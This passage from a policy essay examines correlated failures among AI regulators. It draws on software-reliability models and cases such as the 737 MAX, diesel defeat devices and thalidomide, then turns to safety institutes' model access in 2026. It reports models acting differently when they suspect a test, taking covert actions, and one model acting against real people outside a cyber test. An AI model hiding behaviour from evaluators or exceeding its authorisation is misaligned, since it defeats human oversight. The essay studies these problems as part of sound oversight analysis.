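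The same reasoning applies to honest error among regulators. Suppose nine in ten dangerous AI models are dangerous in a familiar way, and each regulator misses 5 per cent of these. The rest are dangerous in an unfamiliar way, and each regulator misses 80 per cent of them. Each regulator then misses 12.5 per cent of dangerous models overall. If ten such regulators failed independently, about one dangerous model in a billion would get past all ten. In this example, about one in a hundred does, and almost all of those are dangerous in the unfamiliar way.

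If one regulator missed a danger, the danger is more likely to be an unfamiliar one, so the chance that a second regulator missed it too rises from 12.5 to 53 per cent. Both regulators faced the same hard problem, and the first one's mistake didn't cause the second's.

Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many programs a system would need to keep its failure rate below one in a billion. In their example, the average program failed on two inputs in ten thousand, and very few inputs caused a tenth or more of the programs to fail. A majority vote among five programs would have been enough if the programs had failed independently, but with the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed, it took 17. They had no data from which to estimate a realistic pattern of difficulty, so the example shows how large the error from assuming independence can be, but not its usual size. They also criticised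 an earlier model for trying to represent the dependence between failures with a single correlation coefficient.

### Majority votes among correlated voters

The best-known argument for trusting the agreement of many judges is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the voters err independently, the chance that the majority is right rises towards 100 per cent as the group grows. When each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent.

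Correlation limits this improvement. In the shared-cause example, a majority can never be honest more than 95 per cent of the time, because every regulator is captured in the remaining 5 per cent. A large number of competent voters is therefore not enough to produce the near-certainty that the theorem predicts. Krishna Ladha's 1992 article *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* showed that a majority can still do better than a typical voter if the average correlation is low enough.

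Eckhardt and Lee's mathematics shows how far majority voting can reduce errors that come from shared difficulty. As the group grows, the majority becomes certain to get a case right if fewer than half of the voters get it wrong, and certain to get it wrong if more than half do. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar dangers, a single regulator misses 12.5 per cent of dangerous models, and a majority vote among any number of regulators still misses close to 10 per cent, because most regulators miss the unfamiliar danger.

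Adding voters can even make a majority miss more dangerous models. Suppose a tenth of dangerous models pose unfamiliar dangers, and regulators always catch the familiar dangers but each misses 60 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. One regulator then misses 6 per cent of all dangerous models, while a majority of a very large group misses 10 per cent. The single regulator sometimes notices an unfamiliar danger, but in the large group the majority outvotes those who do. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, seven program versions failed less often than any other number, and adding more raised the failure rate. They prove that a majority is, on average, no worse than one program if no input defeats more than half of the possible programs.

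An alarm rule, under which any one regulator can raise an effective alarm, avoids this problem. If each of ten regulators independently misses 60 per cent of unfamiliar dangers, all ten will miss only about 0.6 per cent of those dangers. A network that looks for consensus would discard the minority warnings that make it useful in the hardest cases. But an alarm rule produces more false alarms, and these can also be correlated if every regulator's test wrongly flags the same safe models.

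### Forcing checks to differ

The programmers in Eckhardt and Lee's model all come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989) asked what happens if a project deliberately requires different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Engineers call this forced diversity. Each method now has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A(x) for method A and θ_B(x) for method B. The probability that a program made with each method fails on the same random input is

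P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike the variance in the earlier formula, it can also be negative, which happens if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two programs then fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose half of all dangerous models could help with cyberattacks and the other half with biological weapons. Method A misses 10 per cent of the cyber models and 50 per cent of the biological ones, and method B does the opposite. Either method alone misses 30 per cent of dangerous models. Two regulators that both use method A will both miss 13 per cent. If their misses were independent, they would both miss 9 per cent. If one regulator uses A and the other uses B, both will miss 5 per cent.

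Checks may rarely beat independence like this in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the Knight and Leveson data and a negative one in another experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived. They see no current way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system. Their more useful conclusion is that if two methods are equally good on average, a pair of checks that uses both should be more reliable than a pair that relies on one, even if the methods often struggle with the same inputs. The same applies to larger groups in which any one check is enough. With five checks and three equally good methods, it is better to split the checks two, two and one than three, one and one.

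Diversity does not always help, because a very different method can also be very bad. If the first regulator uses method A, and method B misses most problems of every kind, a second regulator using A may help more than one using B.

Forced diversity can also make a majority vote miss more dangers. If there are six equally common kinds of danger and three regulators all miss the same two, a majority vote misses those two. If instead the first regulator misses kinds 1 and 2, the second misses 2 and 3, and the third misses 1 and 3, each regulator is as good as before, but two of the three now miss each of kinds 1, 2 and 3, so the majority misses half of all dangers instead of a third. If one regulator's alarm is enough to trigger action, the same change reduces the missed kinds from two to none. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix of methods in two-out-of-three systems.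 To benefit from different tests, a network therefore needs to decide what happens when the tests disagree.

### From components to institutions

The formulas for joint failure apply to regulators as well as programs because they follow from the definition of probability. If one event can capture every regulator, the network's risk is at least the probability of that event. Regulators with separate offices and staff may still make correlated errors if some dangers are hard for all of them. The decision rule also matters for regulators, as it does for programs.

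The assumption that β is a fixed property of the system does not carry over to regulators. A flood reaches the room that contains all the pumps by chance, but a developer that wants lenient treatment can look for whatever all the regulators share. Suppose it takes one unit of effort to capture a regulator and three to capture the evaluator on which all ten rely. A firm that needs every regulator's silence would need ten units to approach them separately, but only three to get the same result through the evaluator. Past experience with a shared evaluator may therefore be a poor guide, because developers have more reason to influence it as more governments depend on it.

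The Eckhardt and Lee model also assumes that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution. But developers change their AI models in response to tests, and a developer that knows the tests can keep adjusting a model until it passes. This need not be dishonest, since developers are supposed to fix the problems that tests reveal. But the dangers that remain will increasingly be those the tests are bad at finding. If unfamiliar dangers grew from a tenth to half of all dangers in the example above, more than 5 per cent of dangerous models would get past all ten regulators, instead of about 1 per cent, even though each regulator was as good as before at finding each kind of danger.

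Institutions have some advantages over software. A regulator can ask why a colleague abroad reached a different result and reconsider its own, which a faulty program cannot do. How much this helps depends on whether the failures happen gradually or all at once. Wyman and Johnson's *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* explains that hardware failures with a common cause are often spread over time, which has helped nuclear plants cope with them. Identical software can fail everywhere at once. Capture through careers probably resembles the hardware case, since it would take years to spread through ten agencies, and the honest ones might notice the first to change. A flawed test that all ten run on the same new model resembles the software case.

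Incentives also change the value of similar evidence. In Laffont's model of collusion, it is harder for a regulator to hide a danger that another has probably found too. The engineering models leave out this benefit because programs have no incentive to hide what they find. The benefit disappears if the shared cause has also captured the other regulators, because none of them will report what it found. Regulators can thus benefit from seeing the same evidence but still be worse off if they share a funder. Forced diversity against capture would therefore mean different funders and career paths, not just different tests.

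Eckhardt and Lee assume that a perfect voting device combines the programs' answers. AI regulators instead depend on ministers, legislators and the public to act on their warnings, and the developer can try to influence these people too. If the only minister who can act on the warnings ignores them, ten honest regulators fail together.

Finally, nobody can establish that checks are independent just by waiting to see whether they fail together. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail, even though a computer can run such software around the clock. AI regulators have far fewer chances to observe failures, because developers release only a small number of frontier models a year and the most important dangers may never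 have occurred before. A network could operate for a decade without a joint failure and still have a shared cause that captures every member with probability 0.05.

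## Industries in which many regulators failed at once

Regulators have overseen aircraft, cars, banks and medicines for much longer than AI, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of their joint failures in detail. In the cases of the Boeing 737 MAX, diesel cars and mortgage securities, authorities in many countries accepted something that any one of them could have questioned. An American reviewer refused to approve thalidomide while it was sold in dozens of other countries.

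### The Boeing 737 MAX

A new airliner needs approval from the authority of the country where it is designed, and then from the authorities of other countries whose airlines want it. Bilateral agreements let those other authorities accept most of the home authority's findings and examine only selected features. The home authority for the 737 MAX was the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

The FAA had delegated much of its work to Boeing employees, as American law allows. Most aviation authorities delegate this way because manufacturers have expertise that officials lack. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, found that a shortage of resources may have left too few FAA specialists on the project. Some engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had little experience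 with key technical features. The reviewers also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made decisions on the FAA's behalf.

The FAA knew too little about Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software to judge for itself how Boeing proposed to certify it. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. It relied on a single sensor, so a faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing counted on the pilots to intervene but left MCAS out of their operating manual.

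In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to react within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

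The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, the same month as the FAA. Its team had concentrated on the new features that others had pointed out, such as the engines, wing spoilers and cockpit displays. EASA's engineers were free to choose what to examine, but according to the agency's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS as new or critical.

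Brazil's National Civil Aviation Agency (ANAC) came closest to catching the problem. ANAC's *Operational Evaluation Report* (2021) records that its evaluators went to Miami in October 2017 to assess the training proposed for pilots who already flew the older 737. ANAC later explained that this evaluation led it to require MCAS training before any airline could fly the 737 MAX in Brazil. American and European training requirements did not mention MCAS. But ANAC treated MCAS as something pilots needed to learn about, and did not identify the design as unsafe.

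On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond if the plane's software pushed the nose down, and EASA endorsed it the same day. In December the FAA estimated that, without a redesign, more than 15 further fatal crashes could occur over the fleet's lifetime of about 30 years, assuming 99 pilots in 100 responded correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

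The second crash of a 737 MAX, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day and Indonesia followed within hours, while the FAA told other authorities that the aircraft was still airworthy. Britain, Australia, Singapore and the European Union acted on 12 March. Canada and the United States followed on 13 March, after about two dozen authorities had grounded the aircraft or closed their airspace to it.

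The House committee's Democratic staff blamed "regulatory capture" at the FAA. Boeing gained from the FAA's ignorance, because it had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would need little extra training. The FAA's dependence on Boeing for staff and information explains the agency's failure better than the career of Ali Bahrami, which the committee also described. Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety at the time of the crashes, had left the agency in 2013 for a trade association that represents Boeing and returned in 2017, so he was away for most of the certification.

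EASA approved the aircraft in error because it trusted the US regulator, which had come to depend on Boeing. Capture of EASA itself is a poor explanation, since EASA is the lead regulator for Airbus, Boeing's main rival, and had no obvious reason to favour Boeing. Capture in one country can therefore cause honest mistakes in others, and stricter ethics rules for European officials would not have prevented this one.

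EASA spent more than 20 months on its own review of the Boeing 737 Max before letting it fly again. It ran its own flight tests, and its director said that it "did not rely on others to do this for us" (quoted in AINonline's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service*, 2021). However, EASA acknowledges that it relied partly on other authorities' tests for one kind of failure, because the pandemic limited its access to Boeing's simulator.

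Besides the fault in MCAS, the review found that damage to a single bundle of wires could have moved the aircraft's stabiliser without a command from the pilots, which the original certification should have ruled out. EASA prohibited one type of precision approach because its simulator tests did not fully support it. Its engineers also concluded that the weaknesses in how Boeing had developed MCAS were not isolated. A separate regulator could have done this kind of work in 2017 had it not been relying on the FAA.

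EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament in January 2021 that the agency had been reducing its involvement in projects approved by the FAA and would now reverse that trend, as The National's *Europe pledges closer scrutiny of future US jets* reports. Within weeks, two senior congressmen warned in a letter that closer European review might breach the bilateral agreements, according to AINonline's *House Republicans Worry EASA Changing Cert Approach* (2021). In March 2026, Ky's successor, Florian Guillermet, told the Reuters journalists Hepher and Plucinska that "we are trusting the FAA to do the right things". That trust may be justified, but it also shows how a regulator can become less independent as memories of a disaster fade.

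### Diesel cars

A carmaker that wants to sell a new model in the European Union needs approval from only one national authority, and that approval is valid in every member state. A carmaker could therefore sell in all 28 countries that were then members by satisfying only the most lenient authority. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) explains that the authorities leave the testing to technical services, which sometimes carry it out on the manufacturer's premises.

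All the authorities also relied on the same emissions test, in which a car on rollers in a laboratory followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes. Software could easily recognise the test. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with a "defeat device", which turned on the full emissions controls during a test and reduced them on the road.

Other manufacturers had less blatant methods. *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017), by Gieseke and Gerbrandy, the rapporteurs for the European Parliament's inquiry, describes cars whose emissions controls became less effective outside roughly the range of temperatures used in the test. In other cars, the controls became less effective after the engine had run for about as long as the test lasted. The manufacturers generally claimed that they were protecting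 the engine, which the law allowed in some circumstances, but the inquiry rarely found a technical justification.

Researchers exposed the gap by putting portable equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, published measurements of 15 modern diesel cars. On average they emitted about seven times the European limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The group also commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars in the United States. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, generally met the limit. American regulators pursued the discrepancy until Volkswagen confessed.

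European governments then ran their own tests. Powertrain International's *Dieselgate. The European Court of Auditors gave its opinion* quotes the auditors' finding that almost all recent diesel models exceeded the limits substantially, some of them more than tenfold. Between 2001 and 2016, the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars fell by almost 31 per cent in official tests but by only 9 per cent on the road.

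Gieseke and Gerbrandy report that national authorities and the European Commission had known since at least 2004–05 about the gap between cars' emissions in the laboratory and on the road, and that the Commission's own researchers confirmed it repeatedly from 2010–11. Most officials blamed an unrealistic test and did not suspect cheating, though American authorities had caught manufacturers using defeat devices in the 1990s. Before September 2015, no European authority looked for such devices or used any other test when approving cars. Transport & Environment's *See hear speak no evil* drew the same conclusion from the testimony of the German, Italian, Dutch and Luxembourg authorities.

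This looks much more like capture than honest error. A flaw that cost carmakers money would hardly have lasted a decade after officials learned of it. Industry experts made up more than half of the working group that designed the new road test, partly because the Commission lacked technical staff. They repeatedly reopened questions the group had settled. Gieseke and Gerbrandy attribute some of the delay to lobbying and some to governments' wish to spare the industry after the 2008 financial crisis.

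Several governments kept resisting stricter limits after the scandal broke. In October 2015 national representatives agreed that new cars could at first emit 168 milligrams per kilometre in the road test, more than twice the legal limit. The original proposal was 128, according to the European Court of Auditors. Eleven countries had strongly opposed a stricter standard, and some took a different position in public than in the meetings. Dividing authority among many governments slowed the correction because the change needed a qualified majority, which allowed a minority to block it.

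### Credit ratings before 2008

Banks must hold capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses, and they need more of it for riskier investments. Basel II, a 2004 agreement among supervisors of leading economies, let many banks use credit rating agencies' grades to measure that risk. Under its simpler method, a $100 loan to an unrated company typically required $8 of capital, while $100 of mortgage securities with the top grade, triple-A, required $1.60. American rules had treated highly rated mortgage securities similarly since 2001.

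Supervisors in dozens of countries built the opinions of a few private credit rating agencies into their rules. Standard & Poor's and Moody's each had about 40 per cent of the world market, and Fitch had about 15 per cent. The companies that issued the securities paid for the ratings and could try another agency if they disliked one's opinion, so the agencies competed for the favour of the companies whose products they graded.

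The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report found that Moody's gave triple-A ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of those it had rated triple-A in 2006. A US Senate investigation, also published in 2011, found that more than 90 per cent of the triple-A ratings given to subprime mortgage securities (those backed by loans to borrowers with weak credit) from 2006 and 2007 were eventually downgraded to junk, or speculative grade.

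The rating agencies themselves underestimated how correlated mortgage defaults could be. A security backed by thousands of mortgages looks safe if borrowers default for unrelated reasons, such as illness or divorce. The agencies' models relied heavily on years in which American house prices had risen, so they gave too little weight to a nationwide fall that would make many borrowers default together. Supervisors who used the ratings took on this error.

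In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), the economists John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang examined 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities assembled from other debts. They found that one leading rating agency had often approved a larger triple-A portion than its own main model supported. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Honest errors in the model could explain bad ratings, but not why the agency departed from the model in the issuers' favour.

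On the other hand, several large banks kept highly rated securities on their own books and lost billions, which suggests that many people in the industry believed the ratings. Most likely, commercial pressure distorted the agencies' judgement, and a sincere but mistaken view of house prices made the distortion seem harmless. This could affect the supervisors even if they were not captured, because they had already left the judgement of these securities to the agencies.

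The supervisors had been free to decide otherwise. In a 2001 response to the Basel proposals, Jon Danielsson and colleagues, mostly at the London School of Economics, objected that rating agencies were unregulated and that outsiders could hardly observe the quality of the agencies' estimates. The failure emerged when borrowers stopped paying and the agencies began large-scale downgrades in the summer of 2007, not through the supervisors' own checks.

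National differences in regulation helped only a little. The Bank of Spain made banks hold capital against investment vehicles that banks elsewhere kept off their balance sheets, so Spanish banks largely avoided losses from them, but Spain's property crash then ruined many of its savings banks. Reform was also uneven. A 2010 US law required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules, while the Basel standards still let supervisors elsewhere use ratings, with more checking by the banks.

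### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as a sedative safe enough to buy without a prescription. Companies eventually sold it in 46 countries. The drug could severely malform a child's limbs and organs if the mother took it early in pregnancy, and it harmed more than 10,000 children.

The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned the application to Frances Oldham Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. At the time, a company could legally start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, found the evidence of safety inadequate. Each time Kelsey declared the application incomplete, the company had to resubmit it and the 60 days began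 again.

In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking thalidomide for a long time. She asked Merrell about this and later requested evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Merrell contacted Kelsey and the FDA's managers about 50 times to press for approval. That November the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked the drug to malformations, as did the Australian obstetrician William McBride. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

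Several things made Kelsey's review independent. The law required the company to show that the drug was safe, so Kelsey did not have to prove that it was dangerous. Merrell cited the drug's wide use in Europe, but Kelsey did not have to accept foreign sales as proof. The most important warning came from a source outside the company's control. Kelsey also had relevant research experience from studying how rabbit embryos process drugs in the 1940s, and the FDA's managers did not overrule the review.

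Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in Canada in the same month as in the United States, under a broadly similar law, and Canadian officials cleared the drug within about three months. It went on sale in April 1961 and stayed on the market until March 1962, more than three months after the German and British withdrawals. The two neighbouring regulators received applications from the same company and reached opposite results. A separate regulator can therefore make a difference even when much of the evidence is the same, provided it is willing to find that evidence insufficient.

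Britain and West Germany failed to protect patients from thalidomide because they did not require official proof of a new drug's safety before sale, and trust in the manufacturers made this worse. Neither country had an approval process to capture, so this was not a case of one honest American regulator surrounded by captured ones. The American safeguards also had gaps. Drug trials needed no approval, so Merrell could give more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors as part of supposed trials, and at least 17 children in the United States were born with injuries from the drug.

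Kelsey also had some luck. Her original objections did not concern malformations, but they delayed approval long enough for doctors in countries that had already allowed the drug to discover the malformations it was causing. This kind of protection works only if a product reaches different countries at different times, and AI developers often release a model in much of the world on the same day.

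### Does dispersal help more after a fault is known?

| Case | What the regulators shared | Capture or honest error | Who exposed the fault | What dispersed authority contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | The FAA's findings, which relied on Boeing | Probably capture through information at the FAA, honest error abroad | Crash investigators | Quick groundings and a separate European review |
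| Diesel cars | One laboratory test and each other's approvals | Mostly capture | Researchers testing cars on the road | American enforcement, but delay within the EU |
| Credit ratings | The judgements of three agencies | Both at the agencies, misplaced trust among supervisors | Borrowers who stopped paying | Little |
| Thalidomide | The manufacturers' evidence | Mostly honest error and missing checks | Doctors | One large country kept it off the market |

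The 737 MAX case suggests that having many regulators helps more with correcting a fault than with finding it. Dozens of authorities missed the danger, but after the second crash, China could ground the aircraft without anyone's permission. Each further grounding made it harder for the remaining authorities to explain why they had not done the same.

The other cases support this only in part. European officials knew about excess diesel emissions for a decade and did not correct them. Unlike American regulators, European governments had to agree on new rules for a shared market, so no government could impose a stricter test on its own on cars approved elsewhere. Bank supervisors corrected their rules only after the losses. Even with the 737 MAX, more than four months passed between the first crash and the first grounding, although the FAA knew within days that the software had played a part.

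Dispersed authority therefore seems to speed up correction if the evidence is public and each regulator can act alone, but it can slow correction if regulators need each other's consent. AI regulators may benefit less from dispersed authority than aviation authorities did, because an authority can ground an aircraft but cannot recall a model whose weights people have already copied.

The regulators in these cases missed faults largely because they relied on the same inputs, the danger that the common-cause model describes. Having many regulators does not inevitably lead to poor detection. EASA found further problems in the 737 MAX as soon as it did its own tests. The people who exposed the faults had evidence from outside the approval process, such as flight recordings, exhaust measurements from real roads and the medical histories of newborns.

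### The bias in choosing famous failures

These cases are famous because something went badly wrong, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose a network of regulators stops 99 of every 100 dangerous products before they go on sale. The one it misses causes a scandal, and the other 99 attract little attention. Someone who studied only scandals would conclude that the network never detects anything.

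The sample also makes correction look better than it is, because a fault becomes a famous scandal only after someone has found it, and usually after someone has tried to fix it. Such a sample would therefore tend to show poor detection and better correction even if having many regulators affected neither.

Comparisons within a case suffer less from this problem because the regulators faced the same product. Brazil required MCAS training when Europe did not, the United States caught Volkswagen when Europe did not, and the FDA held back a drug that Canada cleared. In all three cases, the regulator that did more of its own checking did better. This is reasonable evidence that independent work helps, but three comparisons cannot show how often it does, and these cases are well known because the difference mattered.

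A fairer sample would include every product that two regulators examined, whatever happened next. *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016* (Maria Kashoki and colleagues, 2020) came close to this. It compared American and European decisions on 107 applications and found that the two agencies agreed more than 90 per cent of the time. They might have agreed so often because both were usually right, or because they studied many of the same company trials and missed the same problems. To find out which, researchers would have to follow the drugs for years and count how many dangerous ones were approved by only one agency and how many by both.

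## Model access that developers and their governments can withdraw

Most AI safety institutes can only ask developers for evidence, whereas drug companies and aircraft makers must give it to regulators before they can sell their products. CAISI, the American institute, relies on agreements with developers. In May 2026 the US government announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the government had also renegotiated older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

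### How the terms of access shape findings

Developers usually share unreleased models voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side", Lawrence Chan said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* in July 2026. Chan had worked at METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models.

Depending on developers for access can affect evaluators' findings even if no developer asks for a favourable report. An evaluator who hopes to test next year's model has a reason to describe this year's problems mildly. A developer can also stop inviting its harshest critics, and the published findings will then be less critical on average, even if all the remaining evaluators are honest.

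The developer also decides what kind of access to give. With the most basic access, testers send the model queries and read its answers, much as a customer would. With deeper access, they can also read the model's written reasoning, train it further, switch off its safeguards or examine its activations (the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer).

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that queries are no longer enough because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Apollo, which tests models for deception, ran an experiment with OpenAI on the model o3. In ordinary test runs, it took covert actions 13.2 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed reasoning in which o3 suspected a test, the rate rose to 24.2 per cent. In a second comparison, they inserted such reasoning, and the rate fell from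 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

Testers with only query access could not have done this, because they cannot edit a model's reasoning. They would have measured a rate close to 13.2 per cent. Ten institutes with the same access would have got about the same result, and averaging their results would only have made them more confident in a figure that was too low. Apollo would benefit from the deeper access it recommends, but the experiment is good evidence that the type of access can change the result.

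Reading a model's reasoning is not always enough either. According to Apollo, Anthropic examined the activations of its model Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken awareness of being evaluated 6.5 per cent of the time. The model mentioned such suspicions only 0.8 per cent of the time.

Assessing some risks requires company records as well as the model, for instance records of how staff use it and what it could tamper with. Anthropic redacted some passages of a risk report on Mythos Preview and said it would show them to some external reviewers, who would comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. An institute not among those reviewers would have to judge the risk from the remaining text.

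Testers also need time. Some of the evaluators who spoke to Axios had only days with a model, when they used to have weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection with other testers, and the number of queries was limited. Rare behaviour is easy to miss in tests this small. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the UK institute carried out 122 runs of a cyber test in July 2026, and that models took unauthorised actions in ten of them. If the institute had done only ten of those runs, chosen at random, it would have had a 41 per cent chance of seeing no unauthorised action.

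A shared limit can also cancel the benefit of having several testers. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, ten institutes that could each make 1,000 attempts would almost certainly see it. If they shared a connection that allowed 1,000 attempts in total, their chance would be 63 per cent, the same as for one institute alone. The evaluators' testimony shows that developers sometimes ration access this way, but not that national institutes share connections with each other.

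The last set of terms concerns publication. METR states in its 2025 report on GPT-5, an OpenAI model, that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR says none of its other published reports had this condition. Such a review can influence a report even if the company changes nothing, because the writers know who will read the draft.

Testers can also publish a result without saying whose model it concerns. The UK institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* covered more than 30 models but gave aggregated results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). In December 2026 the institute published results for a model it called DERWENT without disclosing its developer, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). There may be good reasons for this, such as protecting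 an unreleased product, but other governments cannot easily follow up a warning about a model if they don't know who makes it.

### The White House and the UK institute

Before the UK institute lost any model access, the American government had begun to control who could use new models. In June 2026 it imposed temporary export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. That month two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. According to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026), by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could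 use new models from both developers.

The UK institute could still test Mythos 5 that summer, although Anthropic had otherwise restricted the model to selected American organisations. Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, to a group of US organisations on 1 September without giving it to the institute first. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that American organisations similar to the institute did receive it. For example, the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) includes findings from METR.

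In the same week, the UK institute tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the Cabinet Office avoided criticising Anthropic and told reporters that the two still worked closely together. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that others in Britain feared only Washington would review the most advanced models.

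On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the official reason was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners. A senior official also said the White House did this with every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

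The security reason is plausible for a model that is good at finding software flaws, since American agencies might want to repair their own systems first. It is less convincing for models that are about to go on general sale. Two days before the Politico report, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) interpreted the request as covering these models.

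It is unclear why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the decision to the White House. The official's remark about "every new frontier model" supports this, because it suggests the policy was older than the press report. But such a policy should also have stopped the institute from testing GPT-6 Astra, and it did not.

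Anthropic may instead have had an ordinary security reason. During the July cyber test, one of its models had acted against real people outside the test. In response, the UK institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Only on 1 October did it announce, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could resume most of its testing. Anthropic had also paused some external cyber tests. A developer could reasonably hesitate to send a more capable model, with relaxed cyber safeguards, to a laboratory that was still improving its containment.

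Anthropic may instead have acted out of resentment at the institute's account of that test, which had come out only weeks earlier. The company has not publicly explained its decision, and each of the three explanations fits most of the known facts. They would call for different remedies, because better containment would not address political pressure or resentment.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister. Butcher adds that this restored access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as from Anthropic and OpenAI. The change let developers share models with the institute without defying the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), but did not oblige them to.

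Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. The disruption probably lasted longer, since 40 days passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and the news of the reversal.

The UK institute then regained fairly deep access. It tested a pre-release version of the next Mythos model with the safeguards switched off, 凤凰网 reports. Anthropic released the model on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The institute published results on 2 December. The interruption therefore did little lasting harm to the institute's work, but another request from Washington could stop that work again.

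### When the shared cause is a government

A request from Washington can affect access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the same time, whereas a dispute with one developer would leave an institute free to test other companies' models. The September request concerned only the UK institute, but the White House could make the same request about every institute outside the United States. The developers' home government can therefore be a shared cause of failure, even if the developers want outside testing.

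A government may restrict access because it fears that foreign testers will leak a model or learn to attack American systems, not because it wants to help companies avoid scrutiny. But it may also want its companies to lead the market and dislike foreign criticism of their products. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, who argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On this view, a British-led network that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

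Putting American review first could also leave the other institutes little time for their own tests. If CAISI used up most of the weeks before a release, they would probably rely on its tests instead, much as foreign aviation authorities relied on the FAA when they approved the 737 MAX. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the UK institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, the network would be relying on a less capable reviewer than the UK institute. As in Laffont's model, a developer would also gain more from CAISI's silence if no other institute had the evidence to contradict it.

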